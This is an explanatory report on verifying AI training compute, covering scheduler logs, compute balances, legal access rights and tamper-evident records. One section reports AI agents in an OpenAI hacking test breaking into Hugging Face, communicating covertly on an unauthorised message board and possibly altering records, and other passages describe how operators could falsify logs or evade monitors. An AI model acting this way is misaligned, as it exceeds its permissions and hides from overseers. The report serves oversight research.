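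Slurm records times and chip counts automatically, so honest mistakes in them should be rare. But the user chooses the job name, and a job called "evaluation" could be running any program. The product names in a chemical plant's control-room history have the same weakness. Slurm also counts every chip a job holds, including any the program leaves idle. If an administrator starts a program directly on a server, Slurm may have no record of it.

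Telemetry can fill some of these gaps, but its terms are easy to misread. NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool reports "GPU utilisation" as the share of time in which at least one program was running on the chip, so a chip can show 100% while doing very little arithmetic. Utilisation here means the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run achieves, which is usually far lower.

The training log is the closest counterpart to a batch sheet. At each training step, the program reads a batch of tokens (words or fragments of words), measures how badly the model predicts them (the loss), and adjusts the weights. If a log shows 500,000 steps of 16 million tokens each, the run processed 8 trillion tokens, and inspectors can compare that with the declared total. A checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, is more like the sample that a plant's laboratory keeps from each batch. It lets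 someone examine the model later, but developers usually keep only some checkpoints because each one can fill a terabyte or more of storage.

### Which records the proposals would use

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a design that much of the later work builds on. A chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, would save snapshots of the weights in the chip's memory at random moments. The chip's owner would keep a training transcript (the training data, settings and intermediate checkpoints) to show where each snapshot came from. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could build up a large secret stock.

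Later proposals also have inspectors review more ordinary records. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose that inspectors match chip identifiers against a declared inventory, analyse the chips' activity logs and read the records of large training runs. They cite the OPCW's inspections, including its reviews of plant records, as a precedent for inspecting chip factories. They think inspectors at data centres would probably need chips with built-in activity logs to detect unauthorised training.

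*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses the Chemical Weapons Convention as one of its four models. Under the proposal, auditors would review logs of compute use, and software would flag cases where the hours exceeded what a declared project required. This is close to a material balance, but it only works if someone can estimate how many hours the project should have taken.

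*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a more detailed audit of cloud providers, designed for American export controls. The provider would collect its allocation logs, calculate how many operations each customer's jobs performed, add them up and check the jobs against the chip-hours it billed. It would report the totals twice a year. Because the provider performs all these steps itself, the check mainly tests whether its own records agree. Comparing them with the customers' copies of the bills would provide stronger evidence.

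Clusters already produce most of the records in the table, but activity logs inside the chips have only been proposed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a rating of "low technological readiness" for on-chip mechanisms, which have no working prototypes, but describes chip registries as feasible in the near term.

The records an agreement needs also depend on what it limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that a limit can apply to total operations or to processing speed. Inspectors could check a limit on a site's processing speed by counting its chips and multiplying by each chip's peak speed. To check a limit on the operations in one training run, they'd also need to know how long the chips ran and what they were doing.

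### The compute balance

A cluster's supply of chip-hours is fixed by its size. Every hour, 10,000 chips provide 10,000 chip-hours, and inspectors can try to account for all of them:

> chips × hours = declared jobs + idle time + repairs + other explained use + unexplained remainder

Suppose an invented cluster has 10,000 H100s and inspectors examine a 30-day month:

| Entry | Chip-hours |
| --- | --- |
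| Available (10,000 chips × 720 hours) | 7,200,000 |
| Declared jobs | 5,900,000 |
| Idle time | 600,000 |
| Repairs and maintenance | 400,000 |
| Tests by the cluster's own staff | 100,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | 200,000 |

The remainder is under 3% of the total but large in absolute terms. Training a model at 40% utilisation, the chips could perform about 2.8 × 10²³ operations in those hours. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, one of the largest language models of 2020, took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, according to the figures in Shavit.

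Measurement error is a much smaller problem here than in the chemical balance, because a scheduler records times to the second and inspectors can count chips exactly. It is harder to tell whether the hours are labeled truthfully, since someone hiding a job could record its hours as repairs or idle time.

Inspectors can test some of those labels against outside figures. A study quoted in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* found that a supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 GPUs a year. At that rate, the invented cluster would replace about four chips a month. Even if each replacement took a whole eight-chip server offline for two weeks, that would account for only about 10,000 chip-hours. The other 390,000 chip-hours of claimed repairs would need another explanation, such as software faults, cooling problems or planned upgrades.

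Idle time needs a similar test. Slurm can already report how a cluster's time divides into allocated, idle, down and planned downtime. But if the software counts whatever is left over as idle, the categories will always add up to the total, just as any chemical balance will close if unlimited losses are allowed.

Power readings are a better test. Suppose an idle chip draws 70 watts and a busy one 600. If the 600,000 hours booked as idle were really busy, the chips would use about 320 megawatt-hours more than the declared work explains. A meter should show that increase of nearly 9%. It would help much less if the hidden work ran inside a declared job, where inspectors would expect high power use anyway.

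### From chip-hours to training

A balanced month of chip-hours shows only that every hour has a label. To check whether a job labelled as training really trained the declared model, inspectors need to estimate how much computing that model required. For an ordinary language model, a common approximation is:

> training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, including its weights. For each token, the program multiplies by each parameter and adds the result, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each one. This count leaves out some smaller calculations, and it needs changing for models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

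The same number can be estimated from the hardware:

> operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

If a developer declares the parameters and tokens, inspectors can calculate the operations with the first formula. They can then divide by the chip's peak speed and the utilisation to get the chip-hours the run should have taken. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of three ways to do "compute accounting", its term for comparing a cluster's total use with its declared work.

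Utilisation is the least certain quantity in the calculation. Inspectors can look up a chip's peak speed and count the hours, but Baker and colleagues say utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. Large training runs commonly reach around 50%. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so two competent teams could train the same model at different speeds.

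Chips also repeat some of the arithmetic during training, because recalculating an intermediate result can be quicker than fetching a stored copy. They then perform more operations than the first formula counts, although the repeated operations don't train the model any further. Inspectors who estimated operations from electricity use would have to avoid mistaking this repeated work for an undeclared job.

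### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released the large language model Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It is old by AI standards, but it is a good example because its model card and technical paper give nearly all the figures needed for a balance. Few developers of leading models have disclosed as much.

| Quantity | Figure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 405 billion | Meta |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | Meta |
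| Training operations | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 6 × parameters × tokens |
| Peak speed of an H100 | 989 trillion operations a second | NVIDIA, for 16-bit arithmetic |
| Utilisation | 38–43% | Meta |
| Expected chip-hours | 25–28 million | Calculated from the rows above |
| Reported chip-hours | 30.84 million | Meta |
| Remainder | 3–6 million | Reported minus expected |

The remainder is between 9% and 20% of the reported total. At the same utilisation, the hardware could perform roughly 4 to 9 × 10²⁴ operations in those hours. The top of that range is just under 10²⁵, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Even the bottom is more than the 2.56 × 10²⁴ operations used to train Google's PaLM in 2022. So an inspector couldn't rule out a second, fairly large training run from these published totals alone.

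There is no sign that Meta hid one, and the gap has several ordinary explanations. The cluster had up to 16,384 H100s working in step, so a fault in one chip could stop them all. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day. If each one stopped the whole cluster for 15 minutes, they used up about 1.7 million chip-hours. Meta also said that useful training took up more than 90% of the time. A loss of just under 10% would be about 3 million chip-hours, enough to close the gap at the lower utilisation figure.

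The reported hours may also cover tests, abandoned attempts and the later fine-tuning that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The utilisation figures describe particular set-ups in steady operation, and the average over the whole project could easily have been lower. The weather also had an effect. Baker and colleagues quote Meta's observation that the cluster's speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. One per cent of this run is about 300,000 chip-hours, more than it would take to train GPT-3 on the same hardware.

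The balance depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. If the average was 34.5%, the declared model accounts for all 30.84 million hours. At 50%, it accounts for only about 21 million, and the remaining 9.5 million hours could have supplied 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the European threshold. A developer that can choose its own utilisation figure can therefore make almost any balance close.

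To prevent this, Baker and colleagues would have inspectors assume a high utilisation, so that an efficient secret run couldn't fit into the slack. This would put honest but inefficient developers under suspicion. They therefore propose that inspectors base the assumption on what similar clusters achieve in practice and help slower developers reach it, possibly with compensation. But a developer might be reluctant to let outsiders tune its training code, and a government might not want to help a rival's companies become more efficient.

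Job-by-job records would help inspectors more than a better average. With the scheduler log, they could add up the failed jobs and restarts and subtract them from the total. With the training log, they could see how many tokens the run processed each hour and calculate utilisation for each part of the run. Inspectors with both logs would know much more than a reader of Meta's model card, but they would still depend on records that the developer controls.

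### Narrowing the gap

A second method in Baker and colleagues estimates computation from electricity use. Inspectors would measure the power that the chips draw and multiply it by the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy. That number depends on the type of work, so one reading can fit several explanations. Suppose a reading on one server could mean 100 operations of task A or 200 of task B, while a reading on another could mean 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator who performed 200 operations on each server could claim only 100 on each and leave half the work unreported.

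The third method uses the pattern of power use over time, which tends to differ between training, answering users' questions and idling. Inspectors would count only the chip-hours whose pattern fits the declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies this idea to measurements from an H200, the H100's successor. The patterns could help inspectors check whether a cluster declared to be only answering questions is also training a model. They would be less useful for telling apart two training runs of the same kind.

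*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a data centre. The verifier would store a timestamp and a hash of the traffic, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs correspond to the recorded traffic. This check could expose a job that never appeared in the scheduler log.

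Shavit's method samples chips instead of calculating a balance. If the limit is about 10²⁵ operations and a developer performs twice that many, only snapshots from the second half of the run are useful evidence, because after an earlier snapshot the developer might have stopped before reaching the limit. Even at full speed, that half would take about 115,000 chip-days on H100s. If it lasts 30 days and the developer owns 100,000 chips, it must use at least 3.8% of them.

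If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month. A randomly chosen chip would then have about a 3.6% chance of holding evidence of the violation. Inspectors who checked about 63 chips a month would have a 90% chance of finding at least one with such evidence. If the limit were set at the size of GPT-3's training run, they would need to check about 2,000 a month, because a run that small can be done on far fewer chips.

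These odds don't depend on knowing the utilisation, because the calculation assumes that a violator runs its chips at full speed. A slower run would need more chips or more time, which would make it easier to catch. But the method requires firmware that can save the right part of the chip's memory, and a complete list of the developer's chips. Shavit also found no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until someone finds one, owners would have to exempt some of their chips from this logging, and the inspectors' conclusion wouldn't cover those.

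### Where the comparison with chemicals holds and fails

The chemical balance works because matter doesn't appear or disappear, and a cluster's chip-hours are limited in much the same way. If a developer uses 5 million chip-hours on a secret model, it can't also use them on the declared one. It has to slow down declared work, buy more chips or mislabel the hours, and each can leave traces in other records.

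Computing is also easier to account for than the other inputs to AI development. Baker and colleagues compare chips with data, algorithms, staff, electricity and water. High-end AI chips are fairly specialised and take up a lot of space and power. Training data and algorithms can fit on a disk, and electricity and water have many other uses. Schedule 2 chemicals are similarly specialised enough to monitor without inspecting every factory.

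Compute has no equivalent of closing stock, because chip-hours can't be stored. In this respect they are closer to hours of reactor time than to tonnes of product. In the thiodiglycol example, plant staff can measure the 16.2 tonnes in the tank and check three years of paperwork against that amount. But a chip used for a forbidden model on Monday looks the same on Tuesday as one that stood idle. Inspectors can count the chips on the day they visit, but for past use they have only records and whatever traces the work left in storage.

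Diversion is also harder to detect in compute logs. A plant that diverts thiodiglycol must remove it from the declared stock, and the balance may show the loss. Permitted and forbidden training use the same chips, so a developer can divert computing without moving anything. If it declares a 2-million-hour job as training for a translation model but trains a cyberattack model instead, the compute balance still closes. Shavit notes that permitted and forbidden runs may differ only in code and data, so inspectors would need the training transcript to tell them apart.

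Once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy the weights without reducing the original or leaving a trace in any balance. Shavit adds that others could run the copies on consumer hardware. One diversion of computing can therefore supply any number of users, whereas 5 tonnes of diverted precursor can make only a limited amount of weapon. This gives inspectors a stronger reason to catch a violation during training.

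A developer can also divide its work among several sites. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that a customer could spread its jobs over several cloud providers to stay below a limit at each, and suggests that providers share information. A balance at one provider would miss this even if its records were perfect, and it would not reveal an undeclared data centre. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that a nuclear inspection system built around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

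AI records could be better than chemical ones in one respect, because inspectors could check them by repeating part of the training. The weights from a training run depend on the exact data, settings and order of steps, so inspectors could start from one saved checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next and compare the results. Repeating last year's batch of thiodiglycol would prove little about last year's records, because it would produce the same chemical whatever those records contained. Shavit cautions that repeating a whole training run would take as much compute as the original, and that the results may not match exactly, so inspectors would have to test short segments and allow for small differences.

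### What developers must report now

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most direct reporting duties. A company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation that includes the computing used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy use. On request, it must give this documentation to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. If the training passes 10²⁵ operations, the company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the Commission can update the threshold without the full parliamentary process, which matters because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing.

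A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same figure to define which developers it covers, but its requirements mainly concern safety plans and incident reports. American export rules didn't directly regulate access to chips through the cloud as of July 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, so the compute audits that paper proposes have not been adopted. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department power over such access.

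As with a Schedule 2 declaration, therefore, nobody could calculate a balance from a European filing alone. It contains the total for one model, but it doesn't have to include how many chip-hours the developer had available, what the rest were used for, or the scheduler log that would let someone check. Officials would have to ask the developer for those records separately.

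## Who decides which AI records an outsider sees

An official who wants to read a developer's scheduler log needs either a legal right to see it or the developer's permission. In December 2026 most outsiders still needed permission. The main exception was the European Commission, which can fine developers that refuse to give it documents.

### What firms and states want to hide

A scheduler log contains fewer secrets than a training log. A rival could use the chip-hours of a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B to estimate that the training took roughly 4 × 10²⁵ operations, but couldn't tell how large the model was. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 32 trillion tokens takes about as much computing as one with a trillion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens.

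With the training log, the rival would also know the number of tokens, and could divide the number of operations by six times that figure to get the number of parameters. It could also use the loss to see how much the model improved for a given amount of computing. This would reveal much of the developer's efficiency gains, though the comparison is rough because firms split text into tokens differently. Some developers log the loss separately for code, mathematics and web pages, and those entries would reveal something about the mix of training data.

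The secrets in a scheduler log mostly concern customers and timing. At a cloud provider, the account names and chip-hours show who the customers are and how much computing each one buys. An engineer may also have named a job after an unannounced product. The provider could replace the names with codes, as in the invoice example, though a rival might still recognise a very large customer from its chip-hours.

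Military work is harder to deal with because a defence ministry may consider even its total computing use secret and want its jobs left out of the log. On the invented 10,000-chip cluster, an exemption for 5% of capacity would cover 360,000 chip-hours a month. At 40% utilisation, that is about 5 × 10²³ operations, more than it took to train GPT-3. If the state disclosed the total, inspectors could still estimate an upper limit on the hidden work, but they couldn't tell what it was for.

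### Legal and voluntary rights of access

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model for its documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. That could include scheduler or training logs, although the article doesn't mention them. Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate the model itself, which can include access to source code.

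The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests were its first regulatory move under the Act and followed several hacking incidents involving AI models. They may not test how far the power extends, because a company could probably answer questions about its safety measures without handing over a scheduler log.

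If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used only for military or national security purposes, so the Commission has little claim to the records that states guard most closely.

Starting in 2028, Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315) will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the Act and their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law, says the auditor's pay can't depend on the result.

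The auditor must receive all necessary materials but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026). The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward, but no state body has an explicit right to read it. According to Carahsoft, a technology vendor, officials receive a redacted version, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Because the audit concerns safety duties, an auditor who wanted a scheduler log would have to show why it was necessary.

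At the federal level, giving outsiders access to AI records is voluntary. Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of commitments, including internal controls and outside audits. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The accord gives the auditor no legal claim to a company's logs, so access will depend on the contract each company offers.

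In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match him. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has done similar work. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. A METR employee did the same at Anthropic earlier in the year. Permanent evaluators could follow a training run as it happened, but the company would still decide which systems they could log in to.

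### METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a command line.) OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes in detail what OpenAI showed them and when.

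The reviewers had transcripts of each agent's reasoning, commands and results, and a copy of an improvised message board that about 1,200 agents had used to communicate without permission. These records differ from scheduler and training logs, but the reviewers faced the same problem of judging the whole from the part the firm supplied.

OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. It also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded agents' earlier use of such message boards, which dated back to May, and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation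 were also out of scope. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

The first visit lasted about two days. The reviewers began with some 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more and got about 200 more transcripts, also selected by OpenAI, and the full set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. OpenAI later said it had found the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search is a sensible way to find the worst conduct, but it can miss the agents that did the preparatory work.

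On 3 August the reviewers proposed a broader set of records, but offered to continue with the records they had if they could describe the gaps clearly. OpenAI chose the second option because, it said, collecting everything would take much longer. It invited the reviewers back for 5 and 6 August to ask how it had put the records together.

During that visit they tested the selection by drawing 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found only three, although OpenAI later found six. With so small a sample, six matches would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 16% and 68%. OpenAI then repeated the test with around 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

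OpenAI invited the reviewers back again for 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it had selected the transcripts with a simple search for every agent in the hacking test that had touched the main message board during the week of the attack. The reviewers repeated their test and matched 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their collection, though six of those matches were less certain. With one miss in 100, the true miss rate could still be about 5%. Many transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity, so the reviewers estimated their overall coverage at a bit over 90%.

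They could measure the gap because they had two records of the same events, and OpenAI hadn't selected the messages the way it had selected the transcripts. A chemical inspector does much the same by picking a delivery note and looking for it in the stock book. But the test couldn't reveal everything, because OpenAI had also supplied the message board and agents had communicated elsewhere too.

The reviewers couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. They also couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. In late July, METR had called for investigators to have access to the models, complete transcripts and staff interviews, as The Decoder reported. At OpenAI, METR eventually got nearly complete transcripts and spoke to nine researchers.

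OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the review. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 snippets in the private version, so the reviewers paraphrased some of the others. It removed details of how it had trained the main model and some figures about the scale of the test. The reviewers state at the top of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

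Wijk and colleagues say they couldn't rule out that other models had made a small contribution or that agents had altered some of the records. They hadn't seen OpenAI's own report before publication and didn't check its claims. Their scope also excluded whether the misbehaviour was part of a wider pattern and how training had produced it, which are probably the questions a regulator would most want answered.

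The 2026 reviewers had better terms than some earlier reviewers. METR (2025) reviewed safety tests on an OpenAI open-weight model under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. But the 2026 reviewers still depended on OpenAI's goodwill. They admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

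### Refusals compared with a chemical inspection

| | Who may refuse | Who first judges a request | What a refusal can cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 2 inspection | Nobody may refuse all access, though an American firm can insist on a warrant | The escorts | A formal uncertainty; prosecution in some countries |
| European Commission request | No right to refuse | The Commission, with appeal to the EU's courts | A fine of up to 3% of turnover |
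| Illinois audit | No right to withhold necessary materials | The auditor and the developer | A penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Any signatory | The company | Bad publicity |
| METR's review | OpenAI | OpenAI | A stated limitation in the report |

At OpenAI, the inspected firm also did the escorts' job of deciding which requests were reasonable. No official could overrule it.

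The stated limitation worked a little like the OPCW's uncertainty. The reviewers submitted a draft on 7 August that described the transcripts as a minority of the activity, and five days later OpenAI offered the larger set. The timing suggests that the prospect of that sentence being published influenced OpenAI, although its staff may simply have finished collecting the data. An OPCW uncertainty has more force because it goes to the Executive Council if it is unresolved, whereas METR had nobody to refer its unanswered questions to.

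### Whether a national authority should stand in between

An international inspectorate for AI could copy the chemical system and have a national authority in each country deal with the firms there. An authority with legal powers could demand records without a firm's invitation, and its future access wouldn't depend on the firm's goodwill. It could also employ people with security clearance to check military jobs and report only their total chip-hours. If a customer had spread its work over several cloud providers, the authority could add up the jobs without showing any provider its competitors' business.

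Firms would also have reason to prefer an official body to a small outside group. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Government agencies suffer breaches too, but a state can make leaking a firm's secrets a crime, as Britain does for chemical inspections.

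One argument against letting a government authority decide is that the government has its own interests. It may be the developer's customer, or want the developer to stay ahead of foreign rivals. If the government itself is cheating, the authority could shield the developer, much as escorts could shield a chemical plant.

The public may learn little from such an arrangement, as the United States has shown. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The government kept the framework for these reviews confidential, and in September a coalition letter from ARI (2026), an advocacy group, urged the president to publish it. While the terms are secret, other countries cannot judge whether American officials ask for the right records.

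The European Commission writes directly to companies on three continents, without a national intermediary. It can do so because those companies want to sell in the EU. An international inspectorate could not bar companies from a market, so it would probably need national governments to enforce its requests.

The national authority could compel the firm to produce a full list of jobs and protect the secrets in it, while the inspectorate, rather than the government, decided which entries to examine. METR's experience supports this division, because its coverage rose sharply once OpenAI replaced its own selection with a simple search rule that the reviewers could check.

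### Reviewing logs without taking them away

Inspectors can read sensitive logs on the firm's premises and leave with only their notes. METR's reviewers worked this way, and OpenAI sent them their own draft after they had left. The method protects secrets well, but it lets the firm control the reviewers' time and tools. OpenAI at first limited the reviewers to 40 million tokens a minute when using its model to analyse the records, then raised the limit to 400 million. Without the increase, they would have got through much less of the material in two days.

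Random selection reduces how much the firm has to show. Inspectors should draw chip-hours at random and examine the job that used each one. Drawing jobs from the scheduler log would be simpler, but a secret training run might be one large job among 40,000 small ones, and a sample of 300 jobs would almost certainly miss it. If secret work took up 2% of the chip-hours, 150 draws would have a 95% chance of including some of it. Financial auditors use the same method when they sample individual pounds or dollars instead of invoices. The firm would have to open the training logs of at most 150 jobs, though inspectors would still have to recognise any false labels.

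A third approach is to let a program read the whole log and release only a result. Both sides would examine the program beforehand, then run it on the firm's records inside a sealed computer. The result might show that the declared jobs add up to 5.9 million chip-hours and that none exceeds an agreed limit. Both sides have to trust the computer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* tries to reduce the need for that trust.

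Cryptography could replace some of that trust. The firm would publish a coded version of each log entry, which it couldn't change later. It could then show that the hidden entries add up to the declared total by using a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. This is practical for sums, but proving that an entire training run took place as described would currently take far more computing than the run itself.

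Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a job's size. If inspectors could choose a new limit each time and ask whether the job exceeded it, 20 questions would determine its size to about one part in a million. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance. They should also avoid publishing totals too often, because anyone who compared totals from before and after a customer arrived could work out how much computing that customer used.

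Automated checks are much less reliable when the question calls for judgement. METR's reviewers had over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. The model once missed a large amount of data in a draft chart, and another time it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the reviewers couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

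A firm that failed a check would also have to explain why. If the program reported 200,000 unexplained chip-hours, an honest firm might have a good reason, such as a cooling fault, but inspectors could confirm it only by reading the repair records. The parties would have to agree in advance which logs the firm must open after a failed check, because by then the firm would have a strong incentive to dispute the request.

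## How far AI logs can be falsified and what would expose it

A cluster's operator controls the machines that write its logs. Administrators can usually edit the scheduler's database, and the software that reports how busy each chip is runs on servers they manage. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator could invent readings, or replay old ones from a permitted job while running a different job. An ordinary log from a suspected violator therefore proves little by itself. A cloud provider's log of a customer's jobs is better evidence because the customer can't edit it, though the provider could be helping the customer cheat.

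Forging AI compute logs would probably take fewer people than forging a chemical plant's records. A few cluster administrators could use a program to write months of scheduler entries, bills and training logs that all agree with each other. They would find it much harder to fake evidence they don't control, such as readings from an electricity meter that someone else runs.

### Three falsehoods

The records of the invented cluster of 10,000 H100s could be false in three ways:

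- A misdescribed job: the log lists 2 million chip-hours for training a translation model, but the job trained a cyberattack model.
- An omitted job: the log leaves out a job that used 300,000 chip-hours, and the operator books those hours as idle time.
- Undeclared chips: the inventory lists 10,000 chips, but the firm owns 11,000.

The compute balance can close in all three cases. False labels hide the first two. In the third, the undeclared chips' 720,000 chip-hours a month appear on neither side of the balance. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform about 10²⁴ operations a month, roughly three times the number used to train GPT-3.

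A declaration is incorrect if it misdescribes a job, and incomplete if it omits a job or a chip. Baker and colleagues divide verification in much the same way. They would have inspectors check that declared models came from the declared work, that known data centres have no unexplained use, and that there are no hidden data centres. Most safeguards help with only one or two of these checks.

### Preventing later changes

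An operator can make a log tamper-evident by chaining its entries together. The software calculates a hash of each entry and includes it in the next entry before hashing that one, so the latest hash depends on everything before it. Every hour, the operator sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as the inspectorate. The hash is perhaps 64 characters long and reveals nothing about the jobs.

Suppose that in June an administrator deletes the log entry for a job run on 12 March. Every later hash changes, so the chain no longer matches the hashes that the outsider received in March. The administrator can recalculate the operator's copy but can't change the hashes the outsider holds.

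Inspectors can check one entry without seeing the whole log. The software can build a Merkle tree by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, remains. In a log of a million entries, the operator can prove that one entry belongs to the deposited root by revealing that entry and about 20 hashes. Web browsers already use public logs of this kind to help check the certificates of secure websites.

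The deposit proves only that nobody has changed the log since then. If the operator enters a cyberattack model as a translation model on the first day, the hash chain will preserve the false entry. Jobs that were never logged and chips that never report to the scheduler leave no gap in the chain.

Deposits still make lying harder, because the operator has to commit to one account before it knows what inspectors will check. If it records 300,000 secret chip-hours as idle time on Monday, it can't relabel them as a hardware test on Friday, after learning that a meter showed the chips under heavy load.

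### Readings that the chips sign

A chip could also record and sign its own readings, such as the number of hours it had been busy, using a secret key built in by its maker. Inspectors would check the signature with a matching public key, and a reading that someone had altered after the chip signed it would fail the check.

Signed counters could expose an omitted job. In the earlier balance, declared jobs and staff tests account for 6 million of the hypothetical cluster's chip-hours. If the counters add up to 6.3 million busy hours, the log has left out at least 300,000. A chip that stopped reporting would also attract attention. But the check would miss a chip outside the inventory, because no one would request its counter.

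Attestation extends the idea to software. The chip or server signs a statement of which programs it has loaded, and inspectors compare that with a list of approved versions. To detect a misdescribed job, they would also have to understand what the program does. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, because an operator could disguise its code or the location of its models and data.

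Signed readings are only as trustworthy as the chip's maker. A state may doubt that a foreign company's chips report accurately, and the company's government could press it to hand over the signing keys. Inspectors could in principle scan a sample chip and compare its layout with a published design, but Baker and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem too.

The chip also has to resist physical tampering by an owner who may have it for years. An owner who extracted a chip's secret key could sign any reading, true or false, as if the chip had produced it. If every chip has a different key, each extracted key compromises only one chip, but a wealthy state could afford to repeat the work. Baker and colleagues therefore include tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to design.

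Some of the underlying features are already common, such as secure boot, which stops a chip from starting with unapproved software, but the monitoring itself is much less advanced. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write that tamper-resistant ways to read a chip's counters and self-attesting monitoring firmware do not yet exist. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that chips able to log snapshots of a model's weights are one to five years away.

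Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested what inspectors could learn from trustworthy counters. They recorded nine measures, including power, temperature and memory use, every second during 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 43–87% for the hardest disguised jobs. The researchers assume that the operator can't switch off the counters, alter them or feed in false readings. Nobody has yet built a protection that would ensure this when the operator owns the hardware.

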